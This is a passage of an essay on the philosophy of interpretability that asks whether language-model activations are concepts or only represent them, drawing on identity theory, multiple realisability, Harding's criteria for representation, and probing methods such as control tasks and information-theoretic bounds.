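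Even methods that read concepts directly from activations tend to distinguish a concept from the activations on one occasion, although one could resist this distinction by using "concept" to name those activations. In *ActivationReasoning* (2025), a method for applying logical rules to a model's internal states, a concept is a triple: a name such as "Bridge", a function that computes a score from the activations, and a threshold. The concept counts as active at a given token when the score is high enough. The triple stays the same from one occasion to the next, and the activations only determine whether the concept is active. The method can also infer "Golden Gate Bridge" when "Bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" are all active, which would make little sense if each concept were a set of numbers from one particular sentence.

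There is a separate dispute over whether such features should be called concepts. According to *From Found to Designed* (2026), the features researchers recover from trained models fall far short of human concepts, which are hierarchical and combine freely, so people can handle combinations they have never encountered.

### A single vector carries no information

Let's set all this aside and consider only which thing in the network carries the information that the subject is singular. Harding shows that it can't simply be the activation vector *h*(*s*) that the network computed for that sentence, though this is the natural answer because premise (1) concerns one input.

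Her argument uses mutual information, a standard measure of how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let *Z* be the number of the subject, which varies from sentence to sentence, and let *h* be the activation vector, which varies too. Then

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z* beforehand and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the vector. If half the sentences have singular subjects, *H*(*Z*) is one bit. If the vectors always reveal the number, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is one bit.

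If we replace *h* with the vector for "The man with the children", which is always the same, we learn nothing from its value. Our uncertainty about *Z* is still one bit, so the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0. It would also be zero for any other property in place of *Z*.

Harding accepts that this vector can be said to carry the information that *this* subject is singular, but only relative to a way of decoding vectors in general. Given a decoder that assigns probabilities to "singular" and "plural", we can ask how certain its output is for one vector. A decoder that gives 50% to each extracts no information from the vector, and one that gives 100% to either extracts as much as possible, even if it is wrong. Harding treats the pattern *h*(*D*) as the primary vehicle because the decoder itself has to come from that pattern.

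This is a problem for the whole argument, because only one vector, or part of one, caused the prediction. The vectors for the other sentences in *D* played no part in it, and the network may never have computed some of them. So the thing that caused this prediction is different from the thing that primarily carries the information. A defender of the identity could answer that A was meant to be a kind of state, such as having a high value along a certain direction, rather than a particular list of numbers. A state of that kind can occur on many inputs and cause a prediction on each. This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the claim from one about an event to one about kinds.

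### What "is" could mean

Place distinguished several uses of "is". In "a square is an equilateral rectangle", it is used to give a definition, which no observation could overturn. In "his table is an old packing case", it is used to say what something consists of, which we have to find out by looking. We can add "and nothing else" to both sentences, but not to "her hat is red". Place meant "consciousness is a brain process" in the second way, as a scientific hypothesis. Smart insisted that the "is" expresses strict identity, which rules out calling the relation a correlation because "you cannot correlate something with itself".

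Researchers who say that some activations are the concept of a singular subject could mean at least five different things. The table treats each as a claim about *applying* the concept, because none is plausible as a claim about the lasting capacity.

| Reading of "is" | What it claims | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | A tends to occur when the network applies C | Over a wide range of inputs, A is no more common when the network applies C than when it does not |
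| Causal contribution | A helps to make "waves" more probable than "wave" | Changing A alone makes no difference, and no backup component has taken over |
| Realisation | In this network A fills the role of applying C, which something else could fill elsewhere | A has the wrong causes or effects, for example because it follows the first noun |
| Identity of one event | This occurrence of A is this application of C | Any difference between the two, such as when they happen or what they cause |
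| Identity of kinds | Applying C is having activations of kind A, in every system | One system that applies C without A, or that has A without applying C |

The claim that a single application of a concept is identical to the activations A that caused a prediction is easier to refute than it looks. Suppose that applying the concept includes finding the subject, carrying its grammatical number to the last token and favouring a matching verb. This process runs through several layers, so the activations in one layer are at most part of it. To keep the identity, we would have to expand A to cover the whole process.

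People can know about a concept without knowing about the activations, but this doesn't count against identifying the two. Smart points out that someone who knows nothing about electricity can still talk about lightning, although lightning is an electrical discharge. Similarly, a linguist who had never heard of layers or directions could correctly say that a model had registered a singular subject.

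As with Kozuch and Kriegel's rival explanations, no prediction separates perfect correlation from identity. Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States* (1967), points out that they differ in which questions they leave open. If light only accompanies electromagnetic radiation, we still have to ask what light is and why it occurs, but we don't if light *is* the radiation. Place adds a test for when we can drop those questions. We identify lightning with an electrical discharge because the discharge directly explains what people see when they report a flash. Correlation alone isn't enough, since the tides follow the phases of the moon, but nobody thinks that a table of tides is a record of the moon's phases.

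Some activations meet Place's test better than others. If the arithmetic downstream of A directly explains why the network predicted "waves" rather than "wave", there is little else that "applying the concept" could be on that occasion. An activation that tracked the subject's number equally well, but that no later step used, would be only a correlate.

Two other uses of the word fall outside the table. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a hidden variable behind the text, whose values are attributes such as singular and plural. A concept in this sense is content, so no activation could be one. At best the activations reflect how probable each value is, given the text so far. The other use comes from Richmond's *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, which imagines finding an unknown computer on a beach. We would soon describe some of its electrical pulses as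 1s and 0s, because this lets us use logic to model how the machine's parts affect each other. Richmond thinks that talk of representation in neuroscience works similarly and can explain things without picking out a special property of being a representation. A researcher who labels a direction "the singular subject" may be doing no more than this. The label is then good as long as the grammatical description keeps matching what the network does, and using it doesn't imply that the direction is the concept.

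### The octopus objection

The claim about kinds is the network version of *type identity theory*, which holds that each kind of mental state is one kind of brain state. Putnam's paper contains the best-known objection to it. He says that identifying pain with a brain state requires finding a physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, including mammals, reptiles and octopuses, and that could not occur in any creature unable to feel pain. Putnam admits that such a state could exist, since octopuses and mammals evolved similar eyes from different kinds of cells, and evolution might have produced the same pain state in both too. But the theory requires a single physical state for every kind of psychological state. If even hunger had one physical correlate in mammals and another in octopuses, the theory would be false.

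In philosophy, *multiple realisability* means that different physical states can fill the same psychological role. Putnam concluded that pain is a functional state, which a table of transitions can describe. For each combination of present state and inputs, the table gives the probability of each next state and each output, without specifying what the states are made of.

The objection is very easy to make with neural networks. If a concept is a combination of neurons, the two versions of Solinsky and Pakhomov's toy network, which differ only in their coordinates, have different concepts even though they behave identically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes a more radical case, in which a single system realises the same state differently at different times. The change of attention heads in pythia-1b during training looks like an example.

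McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, draw the usual conclusion that a one-to-many relation rules out type identity. They compare mental states to chess pieces. People can play chess with plastic pieces, coconuts in the sand or images on a screen, so a pawn is defined by its starting position and legal moves, whatever it is made of.

Identity theorists have several replies. The quickest is that hunger is the state of being in either the mammal state or the octopus state, and that the concept is likewise either this direction or that one. Putnam dismissed this as ad hoc, and it does seem to give up what made the identity interesting, since the list would grow with every new model and would not help anyone find the concept in the next one.

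Lewis replies by restricting the identity to a population, as he had already done with the words "for these locks". In *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* he applied this to creatures. Pain may be one state in humans and another in Martians, and a person with an unusual constitution is in pain if they are in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population, usually their own. We could likewise say that the concept's application is A in Pythia-70m and something else in Llama. This reply is coherent, but it requires us to choose the population. A family of models may be too broad if its members use different directions, and even a single model is too broad if its components change roles during training. The population may shrink to one saved copy of one network. The identity would then hold, but we would learn little more from it than that A realises the application of C in that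 copy.

Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, think the objection owes much of its appeal to describing mental states and brains at different levels of detail. Philosophers describe hunger so broadly that a human and an octopus can share it, but describe brains in such detail that no two are alike. A more detailed description of hunger would show that an octopus differs from us in what food it seeks and how. Brains also have a good deal in common when described more broadly, and neuroscientists routinely identify the same areas in different species. They argue that the match between mental states and brain states is much closer to one-to-one when both are described at the same level of detail.

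*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) supports them up to a point. It examined small networks that had learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a twelve-hour clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2. Earlier work had found that such networks use an algorithm called the Clock. The paper found that networks of similar structure tended to use a different one, the Pizza, and that some switched sharply from one to the other as their width or the strength of their attention varied. This looked like a clear case of one skill realised in two ways.

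*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) then re-examined one of the Pizza networks, which added numbers modulo 59. In one group of its neurons, a neuron that responded strongly to a number *a* also responded strongly to *a* + 4 and *a* − 4, so it roughly sorted numbers into classes spaced four apart. Other groups used other spacings, and together the groups narrowed down the answer. This is an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Clock networks did the same thing, so the two kinds of network run the same algorithm at a coarse scale, although they differ at a finer one.

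However, the two networks share an algorithm, not a set of activations, and we can recognise the algorithm only by what the neurons do with numbers. A description coarse enough to cover both networks describes a role, which is close to what Putnam wanted. Bechtel and Mundale would not object, since they hold that neuroscientists identify brain areas partly by function. But this reply doesn't help someone who hoped to find the concept in a new network by looking for particular activations.

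Their advice to use a finer scale for the mental side may be more useful. Pythia-70m and Llama, for example, marked grammatical number slightly differently. They may realise one concept in two ways, or they may have slightly different concepts and would make different mistakes on unusual sentences.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar dispute over "rewired" ferrets. Surgeons redirected the ferrets' optic nerves to the auditory cortex, and the animals could apparently still see. Sceptics replied that the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones, and that their auditory cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. Multiple realisation requires the same function and relevantly different realisers, and the ferrets may fail on both counts. The same questions apply to Pythia-1b. Its accuracy was a few points lower at the end of training than near the start,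 so its capacity was similar but not quite the same before and after the change of heads.

McGrath and Russin hold that studying activations can tell us about concepts even if multiple realisation rules out the identity of kinds. A chess player can ignore the physical properties of the pieces only because the player already knows the rules. A spectator who has to work out the rules by watching can learn a lot from those properties. For example, the pieces in the front row all have the same size and shape, which suggests that they all move in the same way. A set that used coconuts as pieces might lack this clue, but that is no reason to ignore it on an ordinary board. A researcher who wants to know what a network has learned about subjects is in the spectator's position, and can use the activations as evidence of a role without supposing that the role consists of them.

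## When a pattern of activations represents something

Activations can cause a prediction without representing anything. Random noise in one layer might tip a model from "wave" to "waves", but the noise isn't about the sentence's subject or anything else. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Use and usability*: a stroke might change how a frog responds to prey, but not because the stroke has any content. Unlike a mere cause, activations that represent the subject as singular can be right or wrong about it.

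### Harding's three criteria

Harding gives three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations *h*(*D*) represents a property *Z*. The task *D* consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. In the running example, *Z* is the grammatical number of the subject, the inputs are unfinished sentences, and a good output gives more probability to the verb form that agrees with the subject.

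- **Information:** the pattern *h*(*D*) carries information about *Z*.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform the task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for the activation vector *h*(*s*) of some input *s* to misrepresent *Z*.

Researchers test whether the activations carry information about *Z* by training a probe, a small classifier, to predict *Z* from them. They test whether the network uses that information by removing it and seeing whether the outputs get worse.

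Harding defends the criteria mainly through the work of the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who asks in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) what gives a mental state its content. Words plausibly get their meaning from the thoughts of the people who use them, but thoughts can't get theirs from other thoughts without a regress. A direction in a language model raises the same problem, because if a researcher labels it "singular subject", the meaning comes from the researcher.

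According to Shea, an internal state represents a feature if it correlates with the feature and the correlation helps to explain how the system performs a *task function*. The correlation must also hold for a single underlying reason, which rules out coincidences. Performing a task function means producing an outcome that is both robust and stabilised. An outcome is robust if the system produces it in a wide range of conditions, and stabilised if it persists because natural selection or learning favoured it or because it helps the system to survive.

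In a language model, the stabilising process is training, which tends to preserve whatever helps the model match verbs with their subjects. This explains why each of Harding's criteria matters. Activations can help explain why the verb usually agrees only if they carry information about the subject's number and later steps use that information. The task also sets a standard for success and failure, and the model can fail because its activations misrepresent the subject's number.

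Shea has since replied to several critics, including Frances Egan, who argues that content explains nothing in his account. Her objection is somewhat plausible for neural networks, where arithmetic accounts for every output. In the book, Shea argues that even if we knew all the neural causes of some behaviour, we would not know why that neural activity produces that kind of behaviour unless we also knew what the activity was about. Similarly, the arithmetic shows that "waves" got a higher score than "wave", but it doesn't explain why scores computed this way so often agree with English grammar.

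### Misrepresentation and the correction test

Misrepresenting a property is different from not representing it. A layer doesn't represent the subject's number if its activations carry no information about that number. It misrepresents the number when the pattern of activations as a whole carries this information, but the activation vector for one sentence leads the downstream system to process that sentence as if its subject had a different number.

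Harding illustrates this with a hypothetical error. BERT is classifying sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT treated "waltzes" as a verb, as in "She waltzes across the room". To test this, the researcher changes the activation vector so that it marks "waltzes" as a noun, leaves the other information in the vector unchanged, and lets the downstream system finish the computation. If the researcher is right, BERT should now give "grammatical" a higher probability.

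Nobody can simply look at an activation vector and see which part of speech it marks, so the test relies on probes. Let *p* be the true distribution over the labels, which here gives "noun" a probability of 1, and let *g*(*h*(*s*)) be the distribution that a probe *g* computes from the vector. A change *a* to the vector moves it towards the truth if

*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*p* ‖ *g*(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) < *D*<sub>KL</sub>(*p* ‖ *g*(*h*(*s*)))

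for every successful probe that is a plausible stand-in for the way the downstream system decodes the vector. *D*<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. When only one label is correct, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to that label. If a probe gave "noun" a probability of 0.1 before the change and 0.8 after it, the divergence would fall from 3.3 bits to 0.3. Probes for other properties should give roughly the same answers as before. The vector misrepresents *Z* if and only if such a correction improves the output "in an expected way".

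Harding adds this last condition because an output can improve for the wrong reason. A change that pushed BERT towards "grammatical" regardless of the sentence would also fix the error about John. Making the same change to "She waltzes across the room", where "waltzes" is a verb, could catch this. Marking "waltzes" as a noun should make that sentence look less grammatical, because it would have no verb.

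Activations can also be wrong by being too definite. In another of Harding's invented examples, GPT-3 has to identify who was unwell in "The doctor told the patient she was unwell". Its answer is "the patient", but this changes to "the doctor" when "he" replaces "she". Perhaps it represents the doctor as male. The sentence doesn't give the doctor's gender, so a correction would presumably move the activations towards an even split between male and female, and the two answers should become more alike.

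*Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) is an early experiment that came close to running the correction test on grammatical number. The researchers studied an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sentence one word at a time. They trained probes to read grammatical number from its internal states, and the probes showed when and where this information became corrupted in sentences that led to agreement errors. They then used the probes to adjust the internal states during difficult sentences, and the model's accuracy rose substantially. They made the adjustment in small steps, each in the direction that most reduced a probe's error. Harding regards this as an approximation to her test. It relied on a single probe, and nothing prevented the steps from altering other properties.

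A network can make an error even when it represents the relevant information. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes a network that had to supply missing suffixes in Basque. Even when it chose the wrong suffix, its internal state largely contained the information needed to choose the right one. Correcting the representation would presumably do little in such a case, because the fault lies in how the network uses the information.

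### Information, usability and use

Whether the Basque network represented the right suffix depends on what "represent" means. Baker and colleagues sort the uses of the word into three levels. At Level 1, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. At Level 2, the information must also be relevant to the system's goals, in a format the system could use, or both. The retina's output contains enough information to identify an object, but a simple decoder can extract the object's identity only from later stages of vision. At Level 3, the state must affect what the system does. The motion area MT qualifies because interventions there change monkeys' decisions about which way a field of dots is moving.

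| Level | What it takes to represent the subject's number | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Information | The activations depend statistically on the number | Nothing that would count as a misrepresentation |
| 2. Usable | The task requires the number, and a decoder of a suitable kind could extract it | The activations, or the decoder's reading of them, don't fit the task |
| 3. Used | The activations affect the choice of verb | The activations lead to a verb that would suit a different subject, or later layers misuse accurate information |

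Misrepresentation is impossible at Level 1. Someone wearing glasses that flip the image may reach to the left for an object on the right, even though their visual system carries as much information about the object as before. At Level 2, assumptions about goals make errors possible. People sometimes see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose a brain area responds to outlets exactly as it does to faces. At Level 1, it represents "face or outlet" and is never wrong. At Level 2, if we assume the area's task is to find other people, its response to an outlet is a mistake.

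Level 3 also allows for misuse, where a state carries good information but the rest of the system uses it badly. Baker and colleagues describe the person in the glasses this way, and the description seems to fit the Basque network too.

Harding's criteria belong at Level 3 because they require use. Baker and colleagues do not treat this level as the best one, since it excludes, for example, a foreign phrase that someone has memorised by sound and will understand only after learning the language. But the claim that activations caused a prediction *by* representing the subject needs Level 3, and research papers often support only a lower level. When Baker and colleagues polled visitors to their poster at a 2024 conference, some said they thought about representation at a higher level than they published at, and nobody reported the reverse.

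### Whether representations must be able to misrepresent

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, drops the third of Harding's criteria. For Yetman, an internal state represents a feature if four conditions hold: it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state has a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman illustrates these conditions with a map of Toronto. Someone who could use the map only to soak up spilled milk could not exploit its information about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink available where it was printed, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nothing its owner does depends on that information.

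Shea and Harding expect correct representations to explain success and misrepresentations to explain failure. Yetman thinks this is too strong. A traveller who lines up the map's compass rose the wrong way round will fail reliably even with an accurate map. A driver who stays on the highways will do as well with a map that is wrong about everything except the highways as with an accurate one.

These examples count more against the correction test than against the criterion. The criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible, and the highway map does misrepresent the side streets. But correcting the streets would not help a driver who never uses them, so the test would not detect the error. (The traveller with the reversed map is a case of what Baker and colleagues call misuse.) The criterion is also worth keeping because without it we could redescribe any mistake as an accurate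 representation of something more complicated, as with "face or outlet".

Yetman also complains that Harding ties representation to a particular task. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they get between any two points in the city. This criticism seems fair for claims about concepts. Someone with the concept of a singular subject can use it to choose "waves" over "wave", to choose "himself" over "themselves", and to explain why "the man wave" is wrong. Activations that affected only the verb would represent the subject's number for one purpose, which is less than we expect of a concept.

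Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, also leave out misrepresentation, but for a milder reason. They ask when a language model has something like beliefs, which they take to require an internal representation of truth. A state that marks claims as true or false can obviously mark one wrongly, so they consider a separate criterion redundant. They propose four others, all of which come in degrees:

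- **Accuracy:** the state usually marks claims correctly where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it treats "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and it respects logic.
- **Uniformity:** the same way of decoding it works for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- **Use:** the model relies on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

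Herrmann and Levinstein say that coherence and uniformity have no counterpart for linguistic properties in general. But something like uniformity does seem necessary for the *concept* of a singular subject, because having the concept means treating all singular subjects alike. Pythia-70m may not meet this standard very well, since it has several plural marks, one of which responds mainly to nouns for people. Truth may have the same problem. Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark's finding that the direction separating true from false statements about cities seemed to change when the statements were negative.

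### Structural correspondence

All of these accounts can rely on a correlation between a state and a feature. Another family of theories relies on *structural correspondence*, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among other things. The best-known example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus. Each cell fires mainly when the rat is in one location, and cells for neighbouring locations strongly excite each other, so the connections among the cells resemble a map. According to several models of route planning, rats use this map to find the shortest way to a goal.

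*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) discusses similar findings in networks trained only on text. For example, Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produced in three models with a standard chart of how people perceive colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations. The match was modest but statistically significant.

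Such a match is not enough for representation, because structural correspondences are very common. Williams points out that distances in a frog's neural activity might, by chance, match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy. He therefore requires that the system exploit the correspondence. The system's later processing must be sensitive to the relations among its internal states, and its success must depend on how well those relations match the things represented.

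Merullo and colleagues found some evidence of sensitivity. When a model answered a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers added a vector to the activations, which changed the likely output from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector in other contexts tended to change "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu", but had no effect in 37% of cases.

It is harder to show that success depends on a match with the world, because text has its own structure. How people use "turquoise" and "navy" already reflects how the colours are related, so a model might be relying only on patterns among words. Williams suggests adjusting a model's activations to match either the world's structure or the text's more closely, and comparing the effects on its outputs. Capitals would suit this test, because the most common word pairings, such as "Australia" and "Sydney", don't always match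 a country with its capital.

The result would depend on what counts as success. Williams argues, following Shea, that training determines this. Training on next-word prediction favours probable words, while later training on human ratings can favour true answers. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone noticed, "Warsaw" would still be a good answer judged by probability, but not by truth.

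Structural correspondence is less useful for the concept of a singular subject, because grammatical number in English has only two values and so has little structure to mirror. It suits families of concepts, such as colours, places and dates. If structural correspondence gives these concepts their content, then no single direction could be the concept of turquoise, because the direction's content would depend on its relations to the directions for other colours.

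### Singular subject or singular first noun?

Researchers who apply any of these criteria must first choose a property to test for, and they may choose the wrong one. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) discusses an image classifier that seemed to have learned the concept of an airplane while learning to recognise airfields and hangars. Researchers had identified the concept from the image regions that most strongly activated a neuron. But a region that shows an airplane also shows a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and the network might be detecting that instead.

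Herrmann and Levinstein found an example of this problem in earlier work. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes that distinguished true statements from false ones with high accuracy, but none of the statements contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth only in sentences without negation.

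The running example has the same weakness, since "man" is both the subject and the first noun. If a pattern in the activations makes singular verbs more probable, it could represent "singular subject" or "singular first noun". Harding recommends testing inputs where the rival properties differ.

| Start of the sentence | Subject | First noun | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man with the children | singular | singular | waves |
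| The men with the child | plural | plural | wave |
| The children's teacher | singular | plural | waves |
| In the garden, the children | plural | singular | wave |

If the mark is present after "The children's teacher" and absent after "In the garden, the children", it tracks the subject. If the reverse is true, it tracks the first noun.

Suppose the mark appears only when the first noun is singular, so it is absent after "The children's teacher" and the network wrongly predicts "wave". We could say that the mark means "singular subject" and that its absence here misrepresents the teacher. We could also say that it means "singular first noun", that its absence is accurate, and that later layers misuse it. The correction test doesn't distinguish between these descriptions, because adding the mark would make "waves" more probable in either case. The test shows whether activations misrepresent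 a property only if we already know that they represent that property.

On Shea's account, what the mark means depends on how it came about. Williams illustrates this with a frog that snaps at small black things flying past. The habit survived because those things were usually flies, or at least nutritious, so a frog that catches something else has failed. Similarly, training would have favoured a first-noun mark because the first noun is often the subject, and the verb agrees with the subject. On this reasoning, the mark means "singular subject", and the network has misrepresented the teacher.

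Not everyone would accept this reasoning. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about whether the frog's brain represents "frog food" or "small moving objects". If the reasoning is right, a system can represent something without having a concept of it. A network that follows the first noun lacks the concept of a subject, as a frog presumably lacks the concept of nutrition, but its activations could still represent subjects as singular or plural.

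Even a mark that tracks the subject's number in all four sentences could mean something else, such as "a singular verb comes next". "The man with the children will" would help to rule this out, because the next verb is "wave" whether the subject is singular or plural. If the mark is still there and later makes "himself" more likely than "themselves", it concerns the subject. The mark might also mean that there is only one of something. In that case it should be present for a single pair of scissors, although "scissors" takes a plural verb, and absent for a roomful of furniture, although "furniture" takes a singular one.

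Sometimes no sentence in a network's training data distinguishes between two things its activations might represent. English nouns are either singular or plural, so in a network trained only on English, a noun subject is singular exactly when it is not plural. Slovene would distinguish the two, because it has a third form for exactly two things. Harding suggests that when two properties are correlated in the training data, and experimenters can't change the information about one without changing the information about the other, it may be indeterminate which of them the activations represent. That seems right here, since the network's success never depends on the difference.

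This kind of indeterminacy barely weakens an explanation of why the network predicted "waves", but it is a more serious problem for the claim that the activations *are* a concept. "Singular subject" and "subject that is not plural" are different concepts, because a Slovene subject that refers to exactly two things is neither singular nor plural. The activations can't be identical to both concepts, and nothing about the network would make them one rather than the other.

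## What a probe can show

The easiest of Harding's three criteria to test is whether a pattern of activations carries information about a property. If a probe can predict the property from activations it was not trained on, those activations must carry the information. It is harder to say what else the probe's success shows, because some of that success may come from what the probe learned in training rather than from the network.

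### Training and testing a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a layer of a language model carries information about the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. We collect several thousand unfinished sentences, such as "The man with the children" and "The keys to the cabinet", and label each subject "singular" or "plural". We run the model on each sentence *s* and save the activation vector *h*(*s*) that the layer computes for the last token. We train only the probe and leave the model's weights unchanged.

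The simplest kind of probe is linear. For each label, it multiplies every entry of the vector by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant. A function called softmax turns the totals into probabilities:

*g*(*h*) = softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

With two labels, the probe's prediction depends only on the difference between the two totals, so the probe amounts to a single direction in the layer. This is why researchers talk about "the singular direction" when a probe succeeds.

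Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For one sentence, this is minus the logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. The loss is 0 bits if that probability is 1, 1 bit if it is 0.5 and 6.6 bits if it is 0.01, so confident mistakes greatly increase the loss. We then compute the average loss on sentences that we kept out of training. Harding calls a probe successful if this average is below some threshold.

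The conclusions we can draw from a probe's success depend on which sentences we hold out for testing. If nouns such as "man" and "keys" appear in both the training and test sentences, the probe might do well by learning whether each individual noun is singular or plural. We can prevent this by holding out every sentence that contains certain nouns. The test also needs sentences that begin with phrases like "The children's teacher", in which the subject and the first noun differ in number.

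### From the loss to the information

The mutual information *I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*) is intractable, as *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) notes. The last term depends on the true probability of each label given every possible activation vector, which nobody knows. But a probe's loss puts a limit on it. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, derive the limit in a few steps. Write *p*(*z* | *h*) for the true probabilities, *g*(*z* | *h*) for the probe's, and E for the average over sentences. The loss *L* is then

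*L* = E[−log *g*(*z* | *h*)]

= E[−log *p*(*z* | *h*)] + E[log (*p*(*z* | *h*) / *g*(*z* | *h*))]

= *H*(*Z* | *h*) + E[*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*p* ‖ *g*)]

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. It is never negative, so the loss is at least *H*(*Z* | *h*), and therefore

*I*(*Z*; *h*) ≥ *H*(*Z*) − *L*

If half the sentences have singular subjects, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. If a probe then has a loss of 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the subject's number. A probe that always gave the correct label a probability of 0.87 would have this loss. If 90% of the subjects were singular, *H*(*Z*) would be 0.47 bits, and the same loss would give a lower bound of 0.27 bits. Strictly, the bound applies to the expected loss over the whole range of sentences, and the loss on the test set is only an estimate of that.

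When the two labels are equally common, a probe's loss of 1 bit leaves open how much information the activations carry about the label, since another probe might do much better. Barez and colleagues therefore warn against concluding from a probe's low accuracy that a network does not encode a property. The bound can also be far below the true amount of information. A probe that gave the correct label a probability of 0.51 every time would never choose the wrong label, but its loss would be 0.97 bits, which guarantees only 0.03 bits of information.

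Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the probe with the lowest loss, however complex it is, because it gives the tightest bound. They also point out an awkward consequence of this measure: the activations almost certainly contain exactly as much information about the subject as the sentence does. The activations can't contain more, because the network computes them from the sentence, and they don't contain less as long as no two inputs produce exactly the same vector. In the running example, this should hold for the last token's vector in any layer after the first attention step, whether or not the network has learned any grammar.

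Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's activations with a control that kept only the identity of each word. For parts of speech, the estimated information was higher for BERT in just five of eleven languages. For labelling the grammatical relation between two words, which depends more on context, BERT did better in every language but carried at most 12% more information than the control. They suggest that the field needs a definition of how *easy* information is to extract, since we learn so little from the amount of information.

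### When the probe does the work

A powerful enough probe could reconstruct the whole sentence from the activations, parse it and work out whether the subject is singular or plural, even if the network had learned nothing about subjects. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to detect milder versions of this problem. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech, using 45 labels, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For comparison, they created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same in every context. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label.

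They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the two tasks its selectivity.

| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scored a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task, but it was also very good at memorising, so its success is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer reliably helped, but dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, did not.

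Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to tell words apart.

Hewitt and Liang used control tasks to ask whether an accurate probe shows that the activations encode linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues reject the question because there is no difference between the two in terms of mutual information. That is true, but it seems a better argument against relying on mutual information than against control tasks. Identifying the network's concept with its activations requires knowing what the network has learned, which a probe that learned the task by itself doesn't show.

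Control tasks have their own weakness, because they rely on the assumption that activations cannot encode random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model. The probe scored 74% on a control task, only 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. That small gap made it the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The activations probably contributed to the control score, because they encode each word's identity, which determines its random label.

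*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures ease of extraction more directly. Suppose someone already has the activations and we want to send them the labels. The description length is the number of bits we need, counting both those that describe the probe and those that correct its errors. A probe that memorises thousands of words takes many bits to describe, so its accuracy does little to reduce the total.

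Researchers still use control tasks, often designed to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer when patched in elsewhere. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position in the reasoning. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the layers in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

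### Probes as stand-ins for the downstream system

Harding gives a principled reason to limit the complexity of probes. The later layers of a network never compute an explicit probability that the subject is singular, so a probe that outputs one is a guess at how those layers might decode the activations. The probe is too complex if the later layers could not plausibly be decoding the activations in the same way.

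She proposes two constraints on plausible stand-ins:

- **Linearity:** the probe should be linear.
- **Size:** there should be no smaller probe of the same type that does at least as well.

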